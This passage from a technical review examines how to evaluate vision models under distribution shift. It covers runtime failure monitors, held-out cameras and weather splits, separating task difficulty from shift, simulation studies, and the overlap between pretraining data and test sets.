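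Newer studies have similar findings. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers meant to include the right one at a chosen rate. Three standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the strength of the shift had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the drop in how often the set included the right answer. In robotics, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that scores based on unfamiliar internal features varied widely in how well they predicted failure. A likely reason is that robots also succeed in unfamiliar scenes.

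### The case for detecting unfamiliar conditions

Defenders of detection by origin point out that a running system has no labels, so it can't measure its own errors. This is a good reason to build monitors that work without labels, but a weaker reason to test them that way, because held-out recordings usually have labels. The exception is when those labels are unreliable, as in CityCam's heaviest rain.

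A stronger argument is that a model's own confidence may be misleading when its input is poor. Becker and colleagues note that an object detector may find nothing in a badly degraded image and be highly confident in that result. Their monitor therefore assesses the condition of the image independently of the detector's output, and isn't meant to predict whether each output is correct. A warning about a dirty lens is useful even if the detector still works, because someone can clean the lens before the detector fails.

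Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, put the idea to a test on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits the system was designed for. Another checks whether four image properties, such as brightness, are within the range of the training images. A third looks for unusual activity inside the network. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The middle columns give shares of all images, and the last column follows from them:

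| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Network activity | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |

The monitors of flight position and image properties were hardly better than chance at picking out errors, since rejecting images at random would give about 20% in the last column. The network-activity monitor caught nearly as many errors while rejecting far fewer correct answers.

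The results changed when the team degraded the images artificially. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of images. The image-property monitor caught nearly all of these errors (28.1% of all images), while the network-activity monitor caught far fewer (8.0% of all images). But the image-property monitor also rejected correct answers on 66.6% of images. About 30% of its rejections were errors, almost the same as the share of errors among all foggy images, so it detected the fog but did not distinguish wrong answers from correct ones.

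Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. That is reasonable for a landing aircraft if a pilot can take over, but a traffic counter that stopped whenever it was foggy would lose many accurate counts. Dario and colleagues also conclude that all these monitors still reject too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

Detection by origin is also hard to assess fully. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that designers can measure how often a detector raises false alarms on ordinary data, but not what share of all unsuitable inputs it will catch, because they have no representative sample of those inputs. A high AUROC on five held-out cameras therefore doesn't give the detection rate for unsuitable inputs the system meets later. Simple checks are easier to assess. In the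 paper's example, half of the unsuitable cases occur because a car has left Germany, and the system detects this 99% of the time, so that check alone catches 49.5% of unsuitable cases.

### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, propose a compromise that needs no labels during use but tries to ignore harmless changes. Their method, D3M, judges a batch of inputs at a time:

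1. Train a classifier whose last layer can produce many slightly different sets of answers.
2. On batches of ID data, record the largest share of answers on which any of these sets differs from the classifier's main answers.
3. In use, calculate the same number for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it is higher than in, say, 90% of the ID batches.

When the classifier did worse on tissue images from a new hospital, D3M raised an alarm for 89% of batches of ten images and 99% of batches of 50, compared with 14% and 82% for a deep ensemble. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 and applied it to later patients. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other methods. The results were less stable on a small heart-disease dataset, where the detection rate for batches of 50 was 69%, with a standard deviation of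 33 points between runs.

No such method can detect certain harmful changes. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on models for tabular data, notes that without labels nobody can detect a change in the correct answer for a given input. If a city decided to count bicycles as vehicles, the images would look the same, but the old model's counts would be wrong.

### Which standard suits each design?

For held-out cameras, accurate counting should take priority over detecting that the camera is new. The operator who installs a camera already knows it is new, so an alarm adds nothing. The designer should report the counting error at new cameras, then a risk-coverage curve to show whether the model's uncertainty is highest for its worst counts. Detecting an unfamiliar view is useful mainly when someone has moved or replaced a camera without telling the operator.

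For rare events, whether a model should be right or unsure depends on what is still visible to the camera. If a bus hides the road, the model should be unsure, even if the road behind the bus is empty and the model's count is right. The error on a single image is therefore a noisy guide, and the designer needs many separate events to judge the uncertainty. AUROC against ordinary frames from the same camera is a sensible measure here, although most alarms may still be false when the event is very rare. If an unusual vehicle leaves the road visible, the model can still count correctly and should. A classifier cannot correctly label a class that was absent from training, so the best it can do is signal that it is unsure.

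Weather splits should test both the model's accuracy and whether it signals uncertainty. In drizzle, with a clear lens, the model should count correctly and stay confident. As drops build up on the lens, its uncertainty should rise along with its errors. A plot of average error against rain severity should therefore also show average uncertainty. When the rain is too heavy for people to count reliably and there is no second sensor, the designer can only check that the uncertainty stays high until the lens is clear.

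## How can a designer tell that the held-out condition caused the drop in performance?

Suppose a vehicle counter is right on 85% of images from familiar cameras and 65% of images from new ones. The model's unfamiliarity with the new cameras may explain only part of this 20-point gap. The new cameras may film roads where even a model trained on their images would count badly, or they may show heavier traffic, which is harder to count. If most of their recordings come from winter, the season may be the cause. And if the 85% comes from a separate model trained on a random split, that model may have scored higher because it had more training images.

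### Separating difficulty from shift

To separate difficulty from shift, the designer trains a second model on images from the new cameras and tests it on other days from the same cameras. Suppose it is right 77% of the time:

| Trained on | Tested on familiar cameras | Tested on new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cameras | 85% | 65% |
| New cameras | – | 77% |

The 85% and the 77% both describe a model working at cameras it knows, so the difference of 8 points estimates how much harder the new cameras are. The 77% and the 65% come from the same test images, so the difference of 12 points is the cost of not having trained at those cameras:

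20 points = (85 − 77) + (77 − 65) = 8 of difficulty + 12 of shift.

This only works if both training sets have about the same number of images and cameras. If the second model had too few training images, it would score too low, and the new cameras would look harder than they are. For example, a network that Sakaridis and colleagues trained to label Swiss street scenes in bad weather scored 55.3 with 1,600 training images and 49.3 with 200.

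Koh and colleagues argue for the same reason that ID performance should come from the OOD test images whenever possible. They describe five ways to obtain an ID score:

| Comparison | Trained on | Tested on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | New condition | New condition | Needs a large labelled training set from the new condition |
| Mixed-to-test | Both conditions | New condition | One model has to fit both, which may lower its score |
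| Train-to-train | Old condition | Old condition | Includes any difference in difficulty |
| Random split | Random part of all data | Another random part | Includes any difference in difficulty |
| Average | All groups | Average over groups, compared with the worst group | The worst group may be harder |

They did not use test-to-test for any of their ten datasets, because none had enough data from the new condition. The mixed comparison needs less of this data, because the designer replaces only some of the original training images with images from the new condition, keeping the training set about the same size. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% with mixed training and 32.3% with the original training set. Both models were tested on the same images, so harder images cannot explain the gap.

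For the camera traps, Koh and colleagues relied on a train-to-train comparison, which measures in-distribution accuracy on held-out images from the training cameras, because they had assigned the cameras at random. But the gap in accuracy was much larger on their validation cameras than on their test cameras, so random assignment can still leave one group of cameras harder than another by chance.

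### Rain and night compared in both directions

The Swiss dataset allows the full test-to-test comparison, because it has 400 training images for each of four conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues trained one network per condition and tested each on all four. The score is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over classes, out of 100:

| Tested in | Trained on rain | Trained on night | Trained on fog | Trained on snow |
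|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 73.5 | 55.6 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| Night | 46.0 | 59.2 | 40.7 | 38.0 |
| Fog | 65.2 | 58.5 | 68.7 | 59.2 |
| Snow | 63.5 | 49.6 | 59.1 | 70.5 |

The network trained on rain drops 27.5 points, from 73.5 in rain to 46.0 at night. A network trained at night reaches only 59.2 at night, so 14.3 points of the drop come from night being harder than rain and 13.2 come from the shift. The network trained at night scores 55.6 in rain, 17.9 points below the network trained on rain on the same images. The shift causes this loss, but the night-trained network's own score drops only 3.6 points from night to rain because the easier condition offsets most of it.

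Sakaridis and colleagues found that the network trained at night did much better in other conditions than the other networks did at night. This is mostly because night images are harder, although the researchers inferred that what a network learns at night transfers better. Compared with a network trained on the condition being tested, the other three lose 17.6 points at night on average, and the night network loses 16.3 points elsewhere. The loss from training on a different condition isn't entirely due to darkness or rain, since the camera was outside the windshield at night and behind it in rain.

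Holding out each end of a range in turn is a check that takes less work. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) predicted how neurons in monkeys' visual cortex respond to photographs. They held out the quarter of the images with the highest contrast, then the quarter with the lowest, and did the same for brightness and three properties of colour. For the in-distribution test, they held out a random quarter, so every model trained on the same share of the images.

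Predictions were worse than on the ID test whether the high-contrast or the low-contrast images were held out. If high-contrast images were harder to predict, holding out the low-contrast ones should have raised the score, so difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the score is based on a correlation, which can fall merely because the test images are more alike. Madan and colleagues also held out images from the middle of each range. These images are also alike, but their values fall between those of the training images, which makes them a useful control.

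### Matching and reweighting

A designer can rule out some other explanations for the drop while making the split. Interleaving days, as in Caltech Camera Traps-20, keeps the seasons the same in both splits. For a weather split, the designer can pair each rainy hour with a dry hour from the same camera, at the same time of day on a nearby working day. This keeps the street the same and the traffic and daylight similar, but it discards rainy hours that have no match.

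When there are too few recordings to match, the designer can reweight the scores instead. Suppose the average errors, in vehicles, are:

| | Share of ID images | ID error | Share of OOD images | OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 80% | 1.0 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Heavy traffic | 20% | 4.0 | 60% | 4.5 |
| All images | 100% | 1.6 | 100% | 3.3 |

With the ID traffic mix, the OOD error would be 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 2.1 vehicles. The different mix therefore accounts for 1.2 of the 1.7-vehicle gap, and worse counting at the same level of traffic accounts for the other 0.5. That 0.5 could still come from greater difficulty rather than shift, for instance if the new cameras are mounted lower.

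Reweighting is unreliable when one side has very few images of some kind. If only ten OOD images showed light traffic, they would determine 80% of the reweighted score. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the two sides on a mix that gives most weight to what is common in both:

s(z) ∝ p(z) q(z) / (p(z) + q(z)),

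where z is the factor to adjust for, and p and q are its frequencies in the ID and OOD data. In the example, the shared mix is 64% light and 36% heavy traffic. The gap then has three parts:

1. **From the ID mix to the shared mix, with ID errors:** 2.08 − 1.60 = 0.48.
2. **From ID errors to OOD errors, on the shared mix:** 2.58 − 2.08 = 0.50.
3. **From the shared mix to the OOD mix, with OOD errors:** 3.30 − 2.58 = 0.72.

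The changes in mix again add up to 1.2. When z has many values, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell ID from OOD examples and use its probabilities as weights. This would fail for a camera holdout if z were the whole image, because the classifier would recognise each street and the ID and OOD examples would barely overlap. But z can also be the label, or metadata such as the hour.

Each part suggests a different remedy. In one experiment, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicted employment with 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. Much of the loss came from people who looked alike in the data but had different chances of having a job, because the model left out education. A model that included education reached 70% in Maryland too.

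Cai and colleagues also examined satellite images from later years and a different mix of regions. They tested DANN, a training method that makes the features of the old and new images hard to tell apart. DANN reduced the loss from unfamiliar features but increased the loss from features whose relationship to the labels had changed, so it did no better overall. This fits the suspicion that forcing features to match across camera traps discards information about the species.

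An average can also hide a large drop in a small group of images, such as those from one camera at dusk. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a search for such groups, in which an expert first sets the minimum group size and the minimum drop that matter.

### Balancing the other factors when choosing groups

If the designer moves whole cameras or places into the test set, the other factors move with them. The search that Deuser and colleagues used to divide the off-road dataset *GOOSELoc* is an automated way to limit this. The task in that dataset is to find a vehicle's position on an aerial photograph from what its cameras and lidar record. The search balanced season and terrain, with these results:

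| Set | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Paved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 22% | 31% | 21% | 27% | 46% |
| Validation | 14% | 29% | 10% | 47% | 38% |
| Test | 18% | 33% | 29% | 21% | 48% |

The training and test sets match well on terrain and fairly well on season. The validation set, the smallest of the three, matches poorly, with nearly half its scenes from autumn. Season matters because when the best model was given a rough compass heading, its median error on the test set ranged from 11.7 metres in spring to 17.3 metres in autumn.

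But balancing these two factors would not make the sets equally hard. The same model had a median error of 10.5 metres on the validation set and 14.1 metres on the test set, although the validation set has more autumn scenes and more unpaved tracks, both of which were harder in the test. Something else about the places must differ, and one difference is that validation scenes are usually closer to a training scene (a median of 179 metres, compared with 252).

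With ten traffic cameras, a designer can check all 252 ways to choose five for training. A sensible procedure is to keep the divisions in which both groups have similar average traffic, image quality and hours of rain, and then choose among them at random. Choosing at random prevents the designer from picking a division that favours one method. If no division is balanced, the designer should report the imbalance.

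### Crossing factors in a grid

Balancing keeps a second factor from distorting the result, while a grid also measures that factor. Suppose the training set contains only dry recordings from some of the cameras, and the tests cover all four combinations, with these invented accuracies:

| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cameras | 90% | 80% |
| New cameras | 78% | 60% |

Rain alone lowers accuracy by 10 points, and a new camera alone lowers it by 12. If the effects simply added up, accuracy at new cameras in the rain would be 68%. It is 60%, so the combination lowers accuracy by another 8 points. A designer with only the first and last cells would see a 30-point drop but couldn't tell how much came from the rain, the new camera, or their combination.

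CityCam's weather labels and 212 cameras should make such a grid possible. The designer has to remove wet recordings from training even at the familiar cameras, which wastes some data. All the cameras are in one city, so the wet column may represent only two or three storms. The 10-point drop for rain also still combines the difficulty of wet images with the effect of leaving them out of training. To separate the two, the designer would train another model with some wet recordings and test it on the same wet images.

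The driving simulator *CARLA* (2017) came with an early grid of this kind. Models trained in one town under four kinds of weather, and the tests added a second town and two new kinds of weather. However, route length also differed between the towns. On the longest routes, the average distance to the goal was 770 metres in the training town and 360 metres in the new one. A shorter drive gives a model fewer chances to fail, so the comparison may understate the effect of a new town.

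### Changing driving conditions separately and together

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf extend the grid to five factors: the scene (rural or urban), the season, the weather, the time of day and the other agents on the road (cars or animals). They test driving policies, which are models that steer a car from camera images. The tests run in VISTA, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recordings of real drives and lets the model steer through them. Each test condition differs from the training condition in up to three factors and has 100 episodes, each under seven seconds long.

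These are the average drops from the training condition when one factor changed:

| Change | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |

The drops were not additive. Changing from rural to urban and from day to night together reduced performance by 28.6%, less than either change alone, while changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81.0%. For a model without pretrained features, the first change caused the largest drop. The model's success rate was 100% in the training condition and averaged 63% with one change, 56% with two and 49% with three.

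Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges visible again in cities at night. This is possible, but their results for one policy, trained on dry rural roads in summer daylight, point to another explanation:

| Test condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Rural, dry, night | 92.1% |
| Urban, dry, day | 60.6% |
| Urban, rain, day | 80.7% |
| Urban, dry, night | 84.8% |

Rain appears to raise the success rate in the city by 20 points, and street lighting cannot explain that. Since VISTA builds its scenes from real drives, the dry urban daytime test may come from a drive with sharper bends or stronger shadows than the others. If so, much of the 31% drop for urban scenes is due to one difficult road, and the surprising benefit of night disappears. Testing a policy on this road after training it on other dry urban daytime recordings would help show whether the road itself is difficult.

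The large drops for season have a similar problem. Measuring a change from spring to summer requires a model trained in spring, and the study's spring model had five training recordings and no pretrained features. The averages for changes that start in summer include much stronger models, so the 81% may partly reflect a weaker model.

The ranking of factors is therefore tentative, but the study gives good reason to test combinations of factors directly instead of adding up their separate effects. It also shows that a list of five factors does not cover everything that changes between two real recordings.

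### What simulation gains and loses

In a fully simulated world, the designer can set every factor. Sun, Segu and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to make *SHIFT*, a dataset of 4,850 driving sequences with 2.5 million labelled frames. They varied cloud, rain, fog, time of day and the number of vehicles and pedestrians. In the main part of the dataset, all combinations are equally common, so foggy scenes do not have less traffic than clear ones, though they might on real roads.

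They trained models on clear daytime scenes and then changed either the weather or the time of day. These are the scores for labelling every pixel and for detecting objects:

| Test condition | Pixel labelling | Object detection |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 83.6 | 46.9 |
| Overcast, day | 79.4 | 41.1 |
| Rain, day | 54.6 | 41.3 |
| Fog, day | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| Clear, night | 42.8 | 15.4 |

Rain reduced pixel-labelling performance more than fog did, while fog reduced detection performance far more than rain did. Which weather counts as the larger shift therefore depends on the task. Every model was trained on clear daytime scenes, so these scores don't separate the difficulty of a condition from the effect of the shift. The simulator could supply equally large training sets for fog and night, which real datasets usually lack.

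To check realism, Sun and colleagues repeated some tests on the real images of BDD100K. They found a similar pattern of drops and the same ranking of methods, and concluded that findings from the simulation transfer. For accuracy this seems fair. The evidence is weaker for calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. These are the errors of an ordinary network, in percentage points:

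| Test condition | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| Fog | 48.8 | 9.7 |
| Rain | 64.3 | 7.7 |
| Night | 64.7 | 48.6 |

Night made model confidence much less reliable in both the simulation and the real images, but rain and fog did so only in the simulation. BDD100K's broad "rainy" label may account for part of this difference. Even so, a designer who relied on the simulation would have expected severe overconfidence or underconfidence in real rain, whereas the real images showed no more of either than in clear weather.

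A designer can also edit real images. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) adds fog, low light and rain to the same clear view from a real drive and measures how well a detector performs under each combination. The road and traffic stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the edits. As with other artificial corruptions, the result is only as realistic as the added weather.

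### Do real shifts need a realistic mixture?

One objection to separating conditions is that real changes happen together. Winter evenings are dark, wet and busy, and a new camera often comes with a new road and a different mix of traffic. A test that changes only the rain may therefore predict December performance less well than an uncontrolled recording of a December evening. Writing about isolated shifts in general, Koh and colleagues value them for clean analysis but cite evidence that robustness to isolated shifts need not carry over to real ones. In one example, a method improved results on a standard image dataset but worsened them on satellite images.

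Some datasets keep bad conditions separate, while others include combinations. Sakaridis and colleagues allowed only one kind of bad condition in each recording, so their foggy scenes have no rain and none are at night. *BTSeg* (2023) also tests on ACG, a collection of real street images that includes combinations such as rain at night. A model could do well on Sakaridis and colleagues' separate night and rain sets and still fail when headlights reflect off a wet road in the dark.

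The objection is right that single-factor tests can't predict performance in darkness and rain together if the two effects don't add up. But an uncontrolled test predicts well only while the mixture of conditions stays the same. Suppose the December recordings come from an evening with a football match. The score then reflects rain, darkness and match traffic together, and the designer can't adjust it for an ordinary evening. It also gives the designer little help in fixing the model, since better training images of wet roads won't fix errors caused by heavy traffic. Deuser and colleagues, by contrast, kept one vehicle, one set of sensors and one region in order to study terrain and season, and they say that other regions and sensors need their own tests.

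A grid can serve both purposes if its cells include the common combinations. The designer weights the accuracy in each cell by how often that combination will occur in use. In the earlier example, a new camera where 10% of the images are wet would have an expected accuracy of 0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 60 = 76.2%. In a season when 40% are wet, the expected accuracy would be 70.8%. The designer can then check the prediction against a separate, uncontrolled recording from the intended site. If the model does much worse there than predicted, either the cells contain too little data or something outside the grid also affects accuracy.

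## Is a held-out camera or storm still new to a pretrained model?

A split controls only the images used to adapt a model to its task. Most current models start from a network that another team trained on millions of images the benchmark's designer did not choose. If those images include rain, night scenes or buses, removing them from the last stage of training does not make them new to the model.

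CityCam is a mild example because the counting networks use features learned from ImageNet, whose standard 1,000 classes include school buses, minibuses and trolleybuses. A road hidden by a bus, as in BigBus-Shift, may be new to the small counting network, but the features it receives were learned partly from images of buses.

Newer networks are pretrained on far more data, including street scenes. *DINOv3* (2025) lists Mapillary Street-level Sequences, a public collection of street photographs, among the training data of a general-purpose image network. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) trains its network on 161 million images, including 1.46 million from the same collection. About 143 million of the 161 million were found by searching a pool of 2 billion images for ones that resemble existing datasets, including the street scenes of Cityscapes. Images from a driving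 benchmark with similar streets would therefore probably resemble some of this network's training images, even if the pool contains none of the benchmark's own images.

Farajpoor and Narimani treat independence from pretraining as a separate requirement and ask researchers to document whether the test places, dates or sensors appear in the pretraining archive. Ten studies in their audit fine-tuned a pretrained satellite model, and none used a new sensor for its main test.

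### Same image, same camera or same condition

A model can have met the held-out data before in three ways:

- **Same image:** the pretraining data contain a copy of a test image, perhaps at a different size.
- **Same camera or place:** they contain other images from the test camera or the same street.
- **Same kind of condition:** they contain rain or darkness, but from somewhere else.

Test images can duplicate training images even when a team collects the two sets separately. *Standing on Open Shoulders* took its test images from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science project, and its training images from the team's own archive. Of the 21,640 test images, 1,039 (4.8%) were identical to files in the archive, and 954 of those files were in the training set. The team could search the whole archive because it was used only for fine-tuning, but a pretraining collection is much larger and often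 closed to outsiders.

The study removed every sequence that contained a copy, 1,428 images in all, and its first model was then 88.8% accurate. Even if the model had labelled all the removed images correctly, putting them back would have raised its accuracy only to 89.5%, because a few copies cannot change an average much when the model is already right on most images.

Familiar cameras are a greater concern because they can affect many more images. The copies came from 25 of the 51 contributors, whose other images may show the same sites as the training set. Accuracy was 90.3% on 1,850 images from the 26 contributors without copies, so familiar sites do not seem to have inflated the main result. However, this set is too small to detect an effect of one or two percentage points.

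The comparison between base networks was less stable. Starting from a DINOv3-based classifier instead of an older one raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the main set but only 0.1 points on the smaller one. This difference could be due to chance, but it is a good reason to publish both results.

Removing copies of test images from the pretraining data does not remove other images taken in similar conditions. For *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) removed exact and near copies of their test images from a training collection of 214 million images, but the collection still contained about 618,000 camera-trap images. On five camera-trap datasets, the model identified 53.9% of the animals without further training, compared with 31.7% for its predecessor.

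The camera-trap images may not explain all of this 22.2-point gain. The model is also larger than its predecessor, and it gained 17.6 points on average in the nine other tasks, which include fungi and medicinal leaves. To measure how much similar images contribute, researchers have to remove them and retrain the model.

### Removing similar images and retraining

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, did this for CLIP using LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. One of their tests was ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings meant to be out-of-distribution for models trained on photographs. LAION has near-copies of 3.1% of these drawings, compared with only 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

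The procedure has three steps:

1. For each test drawing, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
2. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to the drawing than that one.
3. Train CLIP from scratch on the remaining images.

This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images, and accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that a model trained only on ImageNet, and equally accurate on ordinary photographs, would score about 14% on the drawings. By this measure, CLIP kept about 85% of its advantage over such a model, so close matches were not the main reason for that advantage.

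But the procedure left millions of other drawings in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, went further and removed drawings, paintings and similar images as a kind. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from such renditions, and kept 57 million images that were very likely photographs. They then compared CLIP models trained on equally large sets and tested them on cleaned versions of the usual benchmarks:

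| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained none, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images. The true loss may be larger, because the filter had a precision of 98% on validation images, and about a million of the "photographs" may therefore be something else.

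So familiarity with the kind of image mattered much more than close matches to particular test images. If the same is true of weather, deleting copies of a benchmark's rainy images from the pretraining data would not make rain new to the model.

But neither experiment tested weather or new cameras, so the evidence for traffic cameras and storms is still indirect. A wet street looks more like a dry one than a drawing looks like a photograph, so removing rainy images from the pretraining data might reduce accuracy less. The 2023 study left out iWildCam because CLIP, without further training, classified only 7.45% of its images correctly. According to the 2024 study, its findings should hold for other kinds of image, but some kinds are hard to define. Anyone filtering out rain, for example, would have to decide whether wet asphalt or a few drops on a windshield count.

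### What fine-tuning keeps and loses

Earlier training on rain helps only if the model retains what it learned. When fine-tuning adjusts the weights to fit the training recordings, it can overwrite features that don't help with those recordings. This matters more when the model could already do the task well. CLIP could barely identify iWildCam's animals beforehand, and ordinary fine-tuning more than tripled its score at new cameras. BioCLIP 2 was already better at identifying animals, and ordinary fine-tuning made it much less accurate on later recordings from the 20 camera traps where Jeon and colleagues tested it.

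Part of this drop comes from the test's scoring, which counts each species equally even though two species typically supply about 71% of a camera's images. A model that learns to favour the common species therefore scores poorly.

The recipe that did improve the model's accuracy addresses both problems. Its first part, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction:

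W′ = W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the narrow side is 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This limits how far the network can move from its pretrained state.

The second part is a loss function called balanced softmax. For an image of species y, the loss is

−log( n_y exp(η_y) / Σ_c n_c exp(η_c) ),

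where η_c is the network's score for species c and n_c is the number of training images of that species. With 900 deer and 100 foxes, the counts already favour deer by nine to one during training, so the network need not learn this preference itself. In use, the system drops the counts, and an ambiguous animal gets similar scores for both species.

Jeon and colleagues also trained on images from all periods at each trap, which removes most of the change over time. On 20 traps, either part alone improved on ordinary fine-tuning by less than one point, but the combination helped substantially. The combination beat the unadapted model at 474 of the 546 traps, while ordinary fine-tuning beat it at 332.

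The recipe can still lower accuracy. In the test on later recordings, it did worse than the unadapted model at five of the 20 traps, and at four of those the unadapted model was already above 84% accuracy. At one of the five, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 79.4%. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones can recover some of these losses, but Jeon and colleagues chose the mixture that scored best on the test data, so their reported gains are an upper limit.

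If a pretrained model can already count vehicles in rain, fine-tuning it on dry images and testing it on wet ones mainly measures whether fine-tuning preserves that ability. Benchmark designers should therefore publish the model's ID and OOD scores from both before and after fine-tuning. If the pretrained model cannot count, they can train only a small counting network on its fixed features, as in CityCam, and compare the results with full fine-tuning.

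### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Excludes copies? | Excludes the same camera? | Excludes the same condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for duplicates | Mostly | No | No |
| Restrict the pretraining data | Yes | If the sources are known | If a filter can recognise it |
| Make fresh recordings | Yes | Only at new sites | No |
| Keep test cameras private | Yes | If no other images of the site are public | No |

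Searching for identical files takes little compute but misses resized copies. Looser comparisons find more of these but also flag images that aren't copies. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* compared 31,131 test images with its classifier's training set and found 7,042 candidate near-copies. A pixel comparison and a visual check showed that none of them were near-copies.

That study did not check the training data of a competing model, SpeciesNet, which was trained on more than 65 million images. Any overlap with the test images would have favoured SpeciesNet, but it scored only 53.0%, compared with 90.1% for the study's chosen model. Unchecked overlap is a much bigger problem when the highest-scoring model is the one that may have been trained on the test images.

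Disclosure would let outsiders make these checks, but developers cannot always publish their images. Most of that study's training data came from partners under agreements that forbid release. Camera-trap images can also identify people or show poachers where rhinos live. Developers could instead publish rough locations and dates along with a hash of each file, a code computed from the file that doesn't reveal the picture. This would take little effort, though the hashes would match only exact copies.

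Restricting the pretraining data is the only remedy that can make a condition new to the model, but it also takes the most resources. In the experiment with photographs, the strict filter kept 57 million of 200 million images, although an estimated 61% of the original set were photographs. Each CLIP model then took several days to train on four or eight data-centre processors. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* puts DINOv3's training set at about 1.7 billion images, so few groups besides DINOv3's developer could filter the data and retrain at that scale.

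Fresh recordings should come from new sites as well as from after the model's training cutoff, because a new image from an old camera still shows a street the model may already have trained on. Covering all the seasons takes a year, and people have to label the recordings. Once the recordings are public, the next model may train on them, and the designer has to collect and label a new set. Each new set may also be easier or harder than the last, and running one unchanged older model on both helps estimate the difference.

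A private test avoids some of this repetition, but the organiser has to run every model. This can take little computing if the models are downloadable. The detector and classifier in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* processed 19 images a minute on eight processor threads without a graphics card. At that speed, all 31,131 test images would take about 27 hours. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the organiser has to send the images there and trust the developer not to keep them. Because the test is private, outside researchers cannot inspect the errors or correct bad labels. The organiser should also limit submissions, or developers can tune their models to the hidden cameras by trial and error.

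### Does the user care?

A city engineer might reply that none of this matters, because the goal is correct counts at the next junction, and photographs of rain from the web are welcome if they help.

This is a good reply for a claim about a finished model, because the engineer will install the same pretrained network, with the same earlier exposure to rain images. An error of two vehicles at held-out cameras is a fair estimate of the error at similar new cameras, provided that the pretraining data did not contain the test images or unusually many views of the test streets. Under the same condition, a comparison between two finished models is also valid, whatever the reason one of them is better.

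The reply does not justify claims about how the model learned. If the network had already learned from wet streets, a good score in rain does not show that training on dry streets is enough to count vehicles in the rain, or that a new training method helps networks cope with unfamiliar weather. Using the same pretrained network for every method makes the comparison fairer, but the best-scoring method may simply be the one that retains the most from pretraining. Similarly, a detector that flags the held-out storm has separated it from the fine-tuning images, which is weaker evidence that it would flag something absent from all of the network's training data.

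The distinction can also matter to users whose conditions are rare in public images. Good results on wet streets from an ordinary camera are weak evidence of how a model will perform with an unusual thermal sensor, because pretraining probably included many images of wet streets and few thermal recordings of that kind. Unless the designer has checked the pretraining data, "held out from fine-tuning" describes a test condition more accurately than "unseen".
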